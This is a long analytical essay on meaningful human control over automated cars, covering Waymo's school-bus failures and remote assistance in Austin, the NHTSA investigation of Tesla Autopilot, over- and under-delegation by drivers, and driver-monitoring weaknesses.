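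This is evidence that distant people can control automated cars, but also that their control has limits. A company that can change the behaviour of 3,000 cars with one update has more power over them than a driving instructor has over former pupils. If Texas changed its rule about school buses, Waymo could presumably make its whole fleet follow the new rule. But this kind of control takes weeks to have an effect, and in this case it didn't work well enough.

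Tracing gives a more favourable result. By January, people at Waymo knew that the cars had trouble with school buses, and the recall shows they knew regulators would hold the company accountable for it. They were in a position to understand both the system and their responsibility, which satisfies the looser version of the condition. It is less clear whether anyone fully understood that an agent's wrong answer could undo a correct stop. The agents hold driving licences, train for each type of request and retrain regularly, so they presumably know that their answers matter. But an agent who answers a single question about a car and then moves on to the next has only a limited view of what the answer will do.

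Waymo also wrote that its automation "is responsible for all real-time driving tasks". This is true in the engineering sense, since the automation performs those tasks. But it isn't enough for tracing, which requires a person who can understand why others might blame them.

Outsiders can't fully check either condition. Markey's office asked how often remote staff are called on and how often their input alters a car's driving plan, but none of the seven companies disclosed how often staff intervene. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is not informative, because the cars resolve most of them without help. That is a fair objection to the first figure, but the second would show how much the cars' behaviour depends on human judgement. Waymo logs every interaction and had an outside firm audit its remote operations in 2025. The audit looked at training, procedures and whether the work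 counts as assistance or driving, but it doesn't replace a published rate of wrong answers.

On the available evidence, Waymo's cars seem to be under a fair degree of meaningful human control in much of their ordinary driving. The company reports that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas, which at least suggests that they respond well to common dangers. But the cars did not meet the tracking condition around stopped school buses in Austin in January 2026.

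### With nobody to ask

If Waymo removed its remote staff, a car that was uncertain about a school bus would have to decide without help or wait. Waiting would have been right in Austin, but a car that always waits when uncertain might block an ambulance or sit for an hour behind a broken-down lorry. Engineers would have to decide beforehand which kinds of uncertainty justify waiting, and for how long.

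They would also have to decide when a car may break a traffic rule. Mecacci and colleagues note that human drivers may do so if the violation is necessary to avoid a substantial risk and no more serious than the risk requires, and if they can explain themselves afterwards. Santoni de Sio discusses three ways to handle such cases with automated cars. Legislators can write exceptions into the rules in advance, which moves control to them and, to the extent that they act for the citizens, to the citizens. The car can pass the decision to a person, but only if there is a supervisor or driver. Finally, the car can decide and people can assess its decision later. Santoni de Sio would accept this only if the car's decision demonstrably followed the principles that a responsible person would apply.

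Cars may also learn bad habits from the people around them. The white paper cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft switched off within days in 2016 because users had taught it to make racist comments. A car that learned how to treat school buses from the other traffic in Austin that morning would have learned to drive past them. But a car that follows its rules rigidly may confuse people who expect some flexibility. Engineers therefore have to choose whose driving the cars should learn from. Cars and people also need signals that both can interpret, such as lights that show a pedestrian the car will wait.

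It is hard to show that a car can do all this without testing it among real people, and those tests may endanger them. Santoni de Sio points to Japanese cities, including Fukuoka and Tsukuba, that set up special zones for robots. Developers first show in a laboratory that a machine is safe, then try it in part of a real city with special signs, information for visitors and possibly special insurance. Tests in such a zone could provide evidence for tracking before a car drives unsupervised elsewhere.

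Tracing would still require people, although none would be on call for an individual car. They would have to find out about failures, understand their causes and be able to withdraw the cars if necessary. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded the cars passing the buses, and the school district reported the incidents. A fully automated fleet would depend even more on such reports, because it would have no agent to notice failures.

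### Is it control or only alignment?

If every driverless car in Austin stopped for every school bus, the cars' behaviour would be *aligned* with the reasons of a retired bus driver who had campaigned for years for drivers to do this, but she wouldn't control the cars. Critics can say the same about the legislators, planners and designers whom the theory counts as controllers. If responding to people's reasons is enough for control, then everyone who wants safe streets controls the cars, and it is hard to see how anybody in particular does.

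Some of the theory's defenders invite this criticism. Mecacci and colleagues write that people can count as in control by "merely having those systems reliably aligned to their (moral) reasons", even if they are not actively doing anything.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci describes a related puzzle, the control paradox. According to van de Poel and Sand in *Responsibility beyond Control*, he argues that people use autonomous technologies to gain more control, yet using them means handing over the activity, which looks like giving control away. Van de Poel and Sand see a similar pattern in modern technology generally, which has increased people's collective control over their surroundings but also created risks they can hardly control. Waymo's fleet fits this description fairly well. Engineers can reprogram thousands of cars at once, but the only human judgement about one particular bus came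 from someone far away, who got it wrong.

Defenders can make two replies. The first is that tracking requires the car's behaviour to change with the relevant people's reasons, not only to match them. If the retired bus driver stopped caring about children's safety, the cars would carry on as before, so they do not track her reasons. But if the legislature changed the rule, the cars would eventually change too. This reply works well if tracking concerns reasons that people actually have, but less well if it concerns reasons that hold for everybody, as Veluwenkamp thinks it should.

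The second reply is that tracing limits who can count as a controller. Mecacci and colleagues say that designers must ensure the system never responds to the reasons of people who lack the necessary knowledge and awareness. Taken literally, this goes too far, because a car must stop for a five-year-old at a zebra crossing even though she knows nothing about automated cars. The sensible interpretation is that the car stops because of the reasons legislators and engineers have to protect children, and that the system protects the child without her being one of its controllers.

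Neither reply quite settles the matter, because a person may understand a system and accept responsibility for it without being able to change it. In Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's example, a leader approves drones that nobody can shut down. Mecacci and colleagues mention the capacity to steer a system's behaviour, but only where the system's design calls for it. It would be better to require some such power in every case. The Austin school district, for example, had excellent reasons and knew what the cars were doing, and Waymo's updates were meant to serve the same aim of protecting pupils, but Waymo still decided whether the cars kept running near its schools.

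In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) offer a way to avoid the dispute over who is in control. They argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because either a harm is blameless or the blame belongs indirectly to people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They see the real problem as a *control gap*, in which a machine may expose people to a morally unacceptable level of risk.

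Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define the gap more precisely by distinguishing causal from moral control. An agent has causal control over what it brings about, and it has moral control if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. A control gap exists when a machine's causal control exceeds the moral control that it should have or at least imitate. They call the people who build, maintain and regulate an autonomous machine its *enablers*, as distinct from *operators*, and argue for a duty to close such gaps. Meaningful human control is one of four ways to do so, along with making the machine a moral agent, engineering it for safety and using social control.

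This describes the Austin incident well. The car had causal control over whether it passed the bus but couldn't reliably recognise the reason not to, and the children bore the risk. It also explains what engineers owe the public without suggesting that they were steering. Some of the disagreement then seems verbal, since Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could call a separate lane safety engineering, while Santoni de Sio could call it a means of meaningful control.

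The disagreement about responsibility is more substantial. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* criticises the view that such gaps are a false problem, and argues that responsibility takes several forms, each of which can fail in its own way. In Austin, one could blame Waymo's managers indirectly for relying on a single agent's answer, but parents might still have nobody who can explain why the agent said no. The paper also defines meaningful human control as aligning systems with the relevant human reasons *and capacities*. If "capacities" includes the power to change or stop the system, this definition answers much of the alignment objection.

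With that addition, far fewer people count as controllers. A Waymo passenger controls where the car goes and little else. The Texas legislature has some control over how the cars treat school buses, but mainly through Waymo, which has to put the legislature's rules into software. Waymo's engineers and managers have the most control, because they can rewrite that software or take the cars off the road. They control how the fleet behaves from one update to the next. When the car in Austin moved off, the only person who could have kept it waiting was an agent who apparently didn't realise it needed to wait.

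## Over-delegation: leaving the automation too much

The remote agent in Austin let a car drive on when it should have waited. People who supervise partial automation from the driver's seat can make the same mistake, called over-delegation, whenever the car may be unable to handle something ahead. Santoni de Sio treats over-delegation and its opposite, under-delegation, as failures of *trust calibration*, which means matching a person's trust in a machine to what the machine can do. Drivers who under-delegate may be underestimating the automation or overestimating themselves.

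Researchers knew these errors from other kinds of automation. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used the term *misuse* for relying on automation too much and *disuse* for failing to use it when it would help. Regulators usually use "misuse" to mean using a product against its instructions, but a driver can follow every instruction and still rely on the car too much.

### Comparing two risks

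Suppose a partially automated car is approaching a hazard. Let q be the chance of a crash if the driver leaves the automation in control, and r the chance if the driver takes over.

- If q is greater than r, leaving the automation alone is over-delegation.
- If r is greater than q, taking over is under-delegation.

In an example with invented numbers, a lorry has stopped in the car's lane. The chance of a crash is 10 in 1,000 if the automation stays in control (q) and 2 in 1,000 if the driver takes over (r). The driver judges r correctly but thinks q is only 1 in 1,000, so they leave the automation in control. Over 1,000 such events, this misplaced trust leads to 10 crashes instead of 2.

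Too much trust doesn't always lead to the wrong decision. A driver who estimated q at 5 in 1,000 would think the automation twice as safe as it is, but would still take over, because 5 is more than 2.

A driver can also over-delegate by relying on the automation's average safety record to decide when to step in, even if that record is better than a human driver's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car catches up with another vehicle 100,000 times. In 99,000 cases the other vehicle is moving, and the automation crashes once in 10,000 times while a human driver crashes twice in 10,000. In the other 1,000 cases the other vehicle is a stationary lorry, with the risks given above. Leaving everything to the automation leads to about 20 crashes, and leaving everything to the driver leads to about 22. A driver who took over only for the stationary lorries would have about 12.

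The value of r depends on the driver's state. A driver who looks up from a phone one second before impact may do more harm by grabbing the wheel than by leaving the automation in control, because a takeover needs time. On the definition above, the driver makes no error by leaving the automation in control at that point, but did make one earlier by leaving it to watch the road. The same comparison applies to watching the road, where q is the risk if nobody watches and r is the risk if the driver does.

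Nobody knows q and r exactly, and a crash doesn't prove that the driver over-delegated. In the first example, 2 in 1,000 drivers who rightly take over still crash, while 990 in 1,000 who wrongly leave the automation in control come to no harm.

### Crashes that look alike

Four drivers could hit the same stationary lorry without braking, each for a different reason. The first saw the lorry and expected the car to stop, which is over-delegation in its simplest form. The second was distracted by a crying child and would have turned round even in a car without automation. The third had fainted. The fourth knew that his car often missed stationary vehicles but chose to finish watching a film, which was reckless.

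The fourth driver, like the first, left the automation alone when q was greater than r, so comparing q with r doesn't distinguish them. But the fourth driver's trust was accurate. More information about the car's limits might have saved the first driver, but it would be pointless for the fourth. An alarm might have helped the distracted driver, and only a car that could stop by itself would have helped the one who fainted.

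Real crashes often combine these failures. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a Ford that hit two stationary cars on a Philadelphia motorway at about 3 a.m. on 3 March 2024, killing their drivers. The Ford was running BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. Its driver had been drinking, was probably using her phone, and was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The investigators named impairment, distraction and overreliance on the automation together, and the three seem hard to separate.

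Over-delegation can also cause distraction, since a driver who trusts the car feels free to look elsewhere. In each of its earlier investigations of partial automation, the NTSB had found inattention or distraction that stemmed from overreliance.

### Why drivers trust the car too much

Drivers learn from experience to trust the automation too much. If q is 10 in 1,000, a driver who never steps in still has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through 50 such hazards without a crash, and each success looks like evidence that the car can cope. Half an hour of faultless driving by the car was apparently enough to mislead some drivers in the test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, and owners may experience years of it.

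Improving the automation can strengthen this effect. The NTSB cites research by Reagan and others (2025) in which a carmaker's newer system, which could steer for longer without a break, led drivers to do considerably more unrelated things at the wheel than its older system did. A better system lowers q in most situations, but the car may not be safer if its driver stops watching for the situations where it doesn't.

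Product names may also encourage too much trust. After a long investigation of Autopilot, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) criticised Tesla's choice of name. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the word "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas other makers generally prefer words such as "assist" or "team". This judgement is plausible, but NHTSA did not test how the name affects drivers. Tesla's system also differed from its competitors' in design, so the crash record can't show how much the name contributed.

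Owners also promote the automation to one another. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that some have posted videos suggesting that they can do other things while the car drives. NBC News had found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos don't show how common this is, but a viewer who sees a sleeping driver come to no harm may conclude that the car doesn't need supervision, as a driver with a long clean record may.

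The car's controls can also mislead drivers. A driver who gets no warning may reasonably assume that they are paying enough attention. In the Teslas that NHTSA tested, the wheel resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and trying switched off Autosteer. Other makers' systems paused while the driver steered and then resumed. Tesla's design made it inconvenient to take a small part in the driving, which can discourage drivers from taking part at all.

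### The US investigation of Autopilot

NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021 because Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting emergency vehicles that had stopped at the scene of earlier crashes. By June 2022, when it expanded the investigation as EA22-002, it had examined 16 collisions with emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although every car had registered hands on the wheel. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention warning until the last minute before impact, and four of these gave none at all during that period of Autopilot use.

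These drivers apparently followed the car's instructions. Their hands were in the right place, but they still left the car to deal with a hazard it was about to hit.

The full analysis covered 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside 489 of them, because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. The remaining 467 fall into three groups:

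| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left its lane | 111 | 0 |

The frontal crashes are the strongest evidence of over-delegation. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them. An attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact in 59 of these crashes, and at least ten seconds before in 19 of the 59. Among 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. In one of the fatal crashes, at Warrenton in Virginia in July 2023, a Tesla at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across its path, closely resembling the crash at Williston seven years earlier.

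The automation failed in situations where an attentive driver would probably have succeeded, so the risk q was probably greater than the risk r. The data can't show how often drivers over-delegate, because they include only journeys that ended in a crash, and it isn't always clear from them whether a driver trusted the car or was distracted or reckless. The closing summary slightly overstates the evidence in saying that an attentive driver would have had enough time to avoid or soften the impact in all 211 frontal crashes. The agency had measured that time in only about half of them, and in eight of those it was under two seconds.

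In the accidental switch-offs, drivers who didn't notice over-delegated by leaving the steering to a function that was no longer on. Autopilot combines Autosteer with cruise control, and a firm enough turn of the wheel cancelled Autosteer but left cruise control running. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the switch-off.

The slippery-road crashes are the weakest evidence of over-delegation. A human driver might have lost control on the same wet bend, so it isn't clear that r was lower than q. But Tesla advised against using Autopilot in such conditions, and some of these drivers may have over-delegated when they switched it on.

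NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a permissive system with weak checks on the driver's attention. It did not base this on a raw count of crashes, which would have been unreliable. Tesla's cars usually report a crash automatically only if it sets off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes in US police records. Most other makers rely on customers to report crashes, so they may learn of even fewer. A raw count could therefore understate Tesla's crashes and still make Tesla look worse than its competitors.

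### The recall and its results

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, almost all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. Its filing stated that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA presents this as Tesla agreeing with its findings, but Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla made clear in the same notice that it disagreed and was adding warnings anyway.

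The remedy was a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

- an optional setting that makes an accidental turn of the wheel cancel cruise control as well as Autosteer, so that the car slows noticeably
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the motorway
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a week's suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
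- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in two models

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, concluding that there had been a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Such a gap is close to the definition of badly calibrated trust. On the same day, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, described in its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the update worked. Updated cars had already had 20 crashes of the kinds it had investigated, nine of them frontal. The update had therefore not eliminated the problem, but nobody can tell whether it had reduced the problem without knowing how far those cars had driven.

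In NHTSA's own tests, technicians covered the camera that watches the driver and could find no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began. The setting meant to prevent confusion about Autosteer was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change it while driving. The drivers who most needed these safeguards could therefore avoid some of them.

Nearly all the cars, 2,007,492 of 2,031,220, had the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Yet most of the sleeping-driver videos from 2026 presumably show cars that either had the update or were built later with similar software. In September, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards against drivers who try to defeat the camera by blocking it or wearing sunglasses or hats.

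Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, obeys traffic signals and changes lanes but still requires supervision. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA began investigating 2.9 million cars with this system in October 2025, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA stepped up a separate inquiry into 3.2 million cars over concerns that the system may not warn drivers when visibility is poor. Without a warning, drivers would be more likely to over-delegate because they would not know that q had risen.

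In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three further fatal crashes in federal filings in November, each with one of the two systems reportedly on. Redactions in the records make it hard for outsiders to tell how much the automation or the driver's trust in it contributed.

### Mountain View and the field studies

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot crashed in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. Long Tail Pipe's *Tesla Autopilot under US Dept of Transportation scrutiny* describes how the car veered into the triangle of road where Highway 85 splits from US 101. The driver had been playing a game on his phone.

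The NTSB uses this case to distinguish drivers who disengage unintentionally, as when the mind wanders because nothing demands attention, from those who do so on purpose, by texting or watching videos. It calls Mountain View a clear example of intentional misuse. Playing a game is intentional, but the decision to play can still rest on a mistake. A driver who picks up a phone because he believes the car will stay in its lane is over-delegating, while one who knows that it might not is being reckless. The fact that the driver was playing a game isn't enough to establish which happened here.

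Studies of ordinary journeys suggest that the behaviour is common, though usually less extreme. The NTSB reviews research that recorded how people used partial automation in real traffic. Drivers were more likely to handle phones or the car's screen with the automation on than when driving themselves, and their average and longest glances away from the road were longer. Some of this difference may be because people switch the automation on where driving is easy. A brief glance away on an empty road also adds very little risk, so looking away is not always over-delegation.

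The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed owners of three makes of car with partial automation. The owners said they were more likely to do other things while using it, and they thought this was safer than doing the same things while driving themselves. They may be right, because the car keeps its lane while they read a message. But to judge whether they over-delegate, they would have to compare reading with watching the road, rather than with reading while driving themselves.

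### Whether cameras and warnings help

A hand on the steering wheel is poor evidence of attention, as the Williston crash showed. Of 43 Autopilot crashes for which NHTSA had detailed logs, 37 involved drivers whose hands were on the wheel in the last second. A camera aimed at the driver's face should detect inattention better, because it can track where the driver is looking.

Ford's cars had such a camera, and a crash in San Antonio, Texas, shows how it could fail. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise at about 75 miles an hour hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway. The Honda's driver died. The camera data for the last five seconds record where the Ford's driver was looking:

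| Direction of gaze | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

He spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen. But the system counted a driver as distracted only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and each glance at the road, however short, restarted the count. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

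The Philadelphia crash exposed another weakness. Investigators sat a volunteer in the same model of car and had him look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system consistently registered him as looking at the road, because the phone was outside the camera's view and his eyes pointed roughly toward the road.

Both faults have known remedies. To earn a top rating from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, a car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds in any 30. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The car must also detect when the driver is holding a phone. The San Antonio driver would very probably have exceeded the ten-second limit.

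It is less certain that another warning would have saved the Ford's driver. The car had already warned him 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash, and he had gone back to the screen. A warning corrects over-delegation only if it changes what the driver believes about the danger. If it sounds whenever he looks away, usually with no hazard in sight, he may learn only that the car gives a lot of warnings. Slowing the car when a driver keeps looking away would not depend on changing his beliefs.

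Another approach is to keep drivers involved. The NTSB cites Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), who found that people remained more engaged when they shared the steering with the automation, although the car stayed less closely centered in its lane. BlueCruise allowed this kind of sharing, but neither Ford driver was using it as intended. None of these findings shows how many crashes monitoring prevents, because investigators see only the cases in which it failed.

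### Is it simply the driver's fault?

Tesla tells owners that Autopilot can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times (Associated Press, 2024). One might conclude that drivers who over-delegate have only themselves to blame, because the error is theirs and they ignored a clear instruction.

The regulator, NHTSA, holds that a driver's misuse doesn't rule out a defect in the car, particularly when the design makes the misuse foreseeable. It reasons that a system which depends on supervision ought to help people supervise. The maker may therefore be at fault for a crash, but the driver can be at fault for it too.

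Whether the driver is to blame depends partly on what they could have known. Ford had designed its cruise control so that, above 65 miles an hour, it would not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. At those speeds the sensors might misclassify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason is dangerous too. Emergency braking could still activate, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect this in conditions like those of the two crashes. The owner's manual contained general warnings but did not mention the 65-mile-an-hour rule. Anyone relying on the car to stop for the Honda was therefore badly wrong about q, and reading the manual would not have corrected the mistake.

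A defender of the maker can reply that drivers don't need to know where the automation is weak if they watch the road all the time, as the manual requires. In San Antonio, the driver in front of the Ford was watching and swerved around the Honda. This reply is convincing for drivers who chose not to watch, but weaker for those who complied with the car's own checks and got no warning.

Carmakers can foresee that customers will speed, but few people would hold the maker of a fast car responsible for every speeding offence. To hold a maker responsible for a foreseeable error, we also need to show that the product encourages the error and that the maker could have prevented it at a reasonable cost. Tesla's weak attention checks seem to meet both conditions, because its competitors were already using stronger ones. Weak checks are much less of an excuse for a driver who covers the camera in order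 to sleep.

The objection is therefore right about some drivers and wrong about others, but it does not weaken the duty to prevent the next crash. Writing soon after the Williston crash, Santoni de Sio declined to judge the people involved. He argued that it makes little difference to a designer whether a technical fault or a driver's inappropriate use caused such a crash. The designer's concern is whether a better car, or a better combination of car, road and rules, could have prevented it.

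### Can a maker over-delegate to the driver?

In Santoni de Sio's white paper, over-delegation means that a driver leaves too much to the car. The term can also cover manufacturers and regulators who leave a supervising task to people who can't perform it, although the white paper does not use it that way.

In the invented lorry example, a maker that assumes every driver will be watching and will take over expects 2 crashes in 1,000 such events. If only six in ten drivers are alert enough to step in, and the rest rely on the car, the actual rate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10, or 5.2 in 1,000. The maker has overestimated the driver, much as an over-delegating driver overestimates the car.

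The maker delegated too much only if it also had a safer option, such as blocking the feature on roads where it often meets stationary or crossing vehicles. If no available design would do better than 5.2, relying on imperfect supervisors may be the best choice.

The extension is well supported. Calvert and colleagues argue that makers often ask more of drivers than can reasonably be expected, and they urge developers and vehicle approval authorities to take this into account. The white paper itself tells designers to consider whether the human will be able and motivated to do their part, as well as whether the human or the machine does a task better. Parasuraman and Riley had already used the term *abuse* for automating a task without due regard for the people who must work with the automation.

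However, if "over-delegation" is extended to cover giving the driver too much as well as giving the car too much, readers can no longer tell from the word whether the car or the driver should do more. "Over-delegation *to the driver*" is clearer when the driver has been given too much. The two cases also differ morally, because only a driver can accept, refuse or complain about a task.

Ford's record is mixed by this standard. It limited hands-free driving to mapped motorways, so drivers did not have to judge where the feature was safe. But it let them set a speed up to 20 miles an hour over the limit, even with its speed-limiting feature on, and left them to work out how the higher speed affected the car's ability to stop. The NTSB concluded that expecting drivers to understand such limitations "is not an effective safety strategy".

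The American regulator may have over-delegated too. In 2020, after the Mountain View crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA develop standards for driver-monitoring systems and then make them compulsory. By March 2026, NHTSA had done research but issued no such rules. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. With no such standard in the United States, makers there can rely on human supervision without having to show that their cars can detect whether anyone is supervising. But strict monitoring may lead drivers who tire of the warnings to switch the automation off even where it drives more safely than they do.

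## Under-delegation: keeping too much from the automation

A driver who switches the automation off to escape its warnings is under-delegating if r, the chance of a crash with the driver in control, is greater than q, the chance with the automation in control. Researchers have paid this error much less attention than over-delegation, perhaps because it is hard to detect afterwards. If a driver crashes while the automation is off, the police record an ordinary crash, and nobody has much reason to ask what the automation would have done.

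According to Santoni de Sio, drivers may under-delegate because they underrate the system or because they overrate themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vehicle in the next lane starts drifting towards a partially automated car. The chance of a crash is 5 in 10,000 if the automation stays in control and 20 in 10,000 if the driver takes over. One driver takes over because he thinks the automation's chance of crashing is 50 in 10,000. Another judges the automation accurately but takes over because she thinks her own chance of crashing is only 1 in 10,000. Both run the same risk, but a better explanation of what the car can do would help only him. She needs to learn that she overrates her own driving, and carmakers have little reason to tell customers that.

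People may underrate automation because only its failures make the news. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines* that two infamous crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes involved. One was Uber's fatal crash in Arizona. In the other, a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

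Experience doesn't easily correct the error, because a driver who takes over never sees what the car would have done. At 2 crashes per 1,000 takeovers, someone who needlessly takes over 50 times has about a 90 per cent chance of not crashing, and may conclude that they prevented several crashes.

### Takeovers that prove unnecessary

A takeover isn't under-delegation just because the car turns out not to have needed help. In the earlier example of a stationary lorry, almost every takeover would have been unnecessary, but drivers would still have been right to take over each time because they couldn't tell beforehand which cases were dangerous.

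Drivers can also under-delegate without being at fault. If the car doesn't show that it has detected the drifting vehicle, a careful driver may reasonably take over even though r is greater than q, and the fault lies more with the display than with the driver.

Other people drive themselves even though they know the automation would be safer, perhaps because they enjoy a winding coast road. Their trust in the automation is well calibrated, so whether they may take the extra risk is a question about freedom.

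### Small risks that add up

In the example of the drifting vehicle, a needless takeover adds 1.5 crashes per 1,000 events. In the lorry example, wrongly leaving the automation in control adds 8. Per event, over-delegation therefore adds more than five times as many crashes as under-delegation.

The totals also depend on how often each error occurs. If drivers wrongly trust the automation in 1,000 events and wrongly take over in 20,000, over-delegation causes 8 additional crashes and under-delegation causes 30. The two errors would cause the same number of additional crashes if under-delegation were about 5.3 times as common as over-delegation.

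Nobody knows the real ratio. The calculation also weights all crashes equally, although hitting a lorry at full speed is likely to do more harm than a scrape during a hasty lane change. Still, it suggests that a campaign that only told drivers to step in sooner could increase the number of crashes.

### The test driver and the motorcyclist

On the morning of 19 October 2018, a Waymo minivan was driving itself at about 21 miles an hour along El Camino Real in Mountain View, with a test driver at the wheel. According to Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), filed with California's motor vehicle department, a car in the lane to the left began to move over to get past a lorry blocking two lanes. The test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and started moving into the lane on the right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 miles an hour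 had just entered that lane to overtake the van. The van and the motorcycle collided at the van's right rear corner, and the injured motorcyclist went to hospital.

Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, explained in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that the driver was concentrating on the car and did not see the motorcycle, while the software was tracking both. In a simulation, the software slowed the van, moved it slightly within its lane and avoided a collision. If the simulation is right, q was lower than r, and the driver under-delegated.

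However, the simulation comes from a company that wanted to sell automated driving, and Krafcik presented the crash as the type of situation that self-driving vehicles can prevent. TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* objected that Waymo had released no data to test his claim. According to The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Waymo runs such a simulation after every takeover, so it presumably also had results that favoured its drivers, and it could choose which to publicise.

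Part of Krafcik's conclusion doesn't depend on the simulation. The van hit the motorcycle while moving into the right-hand lane, so it would almost certainly have missed the motorcyclist if it had stayed in its own lane. But outsiders have to take it on trust that the van would also have avoided the car coming from the left.

The driver's mistake may not have been taking over. He could have taken control and braked, and the danger came from swerving into a lane he hadn't properly checked. The value of r depends on what the driver does after taking over, so better training might have lowered it. Test drivers are also supposed to step in when in doubt, because the software is unproven, so a policy of taking over early may have been right even if this takeover did harm.

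Crash statistics can classify such a case in opposite ways. Waymo recorded the van on its form as in conventional mode, meaning that a person was driving. In their study of later crashes, Teoh and colleagues count the automation as operating if a supervisor switched it off only to make a last-moment avoidance manoeuvre.

### Remote operators at the wheel

Tesla, unlike Waymo, lets remote staff drive its taxis, and some of these operators have crashed. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three cases from federal filings. In July 2025, an on-board safety monitor asked for help because the car would not move forward. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, after another monitor asked for help with navigation, an operator drove into a construction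 barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026, an operator getting a car out of a dead-end road in Houston hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the first two crashes happened in Austin and that neither car was carrying passengers.

These are poor examples of under-delegation because the automation needed help each time. Without human intervention, the car would not have crashed, but it might not have moved. The crashes still show that a human takeover has its own risks, even at walking pace, because a remote operator has to judge kerbs and slopes without feeling how the car moves.

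Electrek remarks that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but crash reports only cover collisions. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators step in, so outsiders can't calculate how often their interventions end in a crash. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, counts five interventions by remote operators in the federal crash reports available by late November. That count also leaves out any interventions that didn't end in a crash.

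### Too many questions in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

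Citing a public hearing in March 2026, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo's cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

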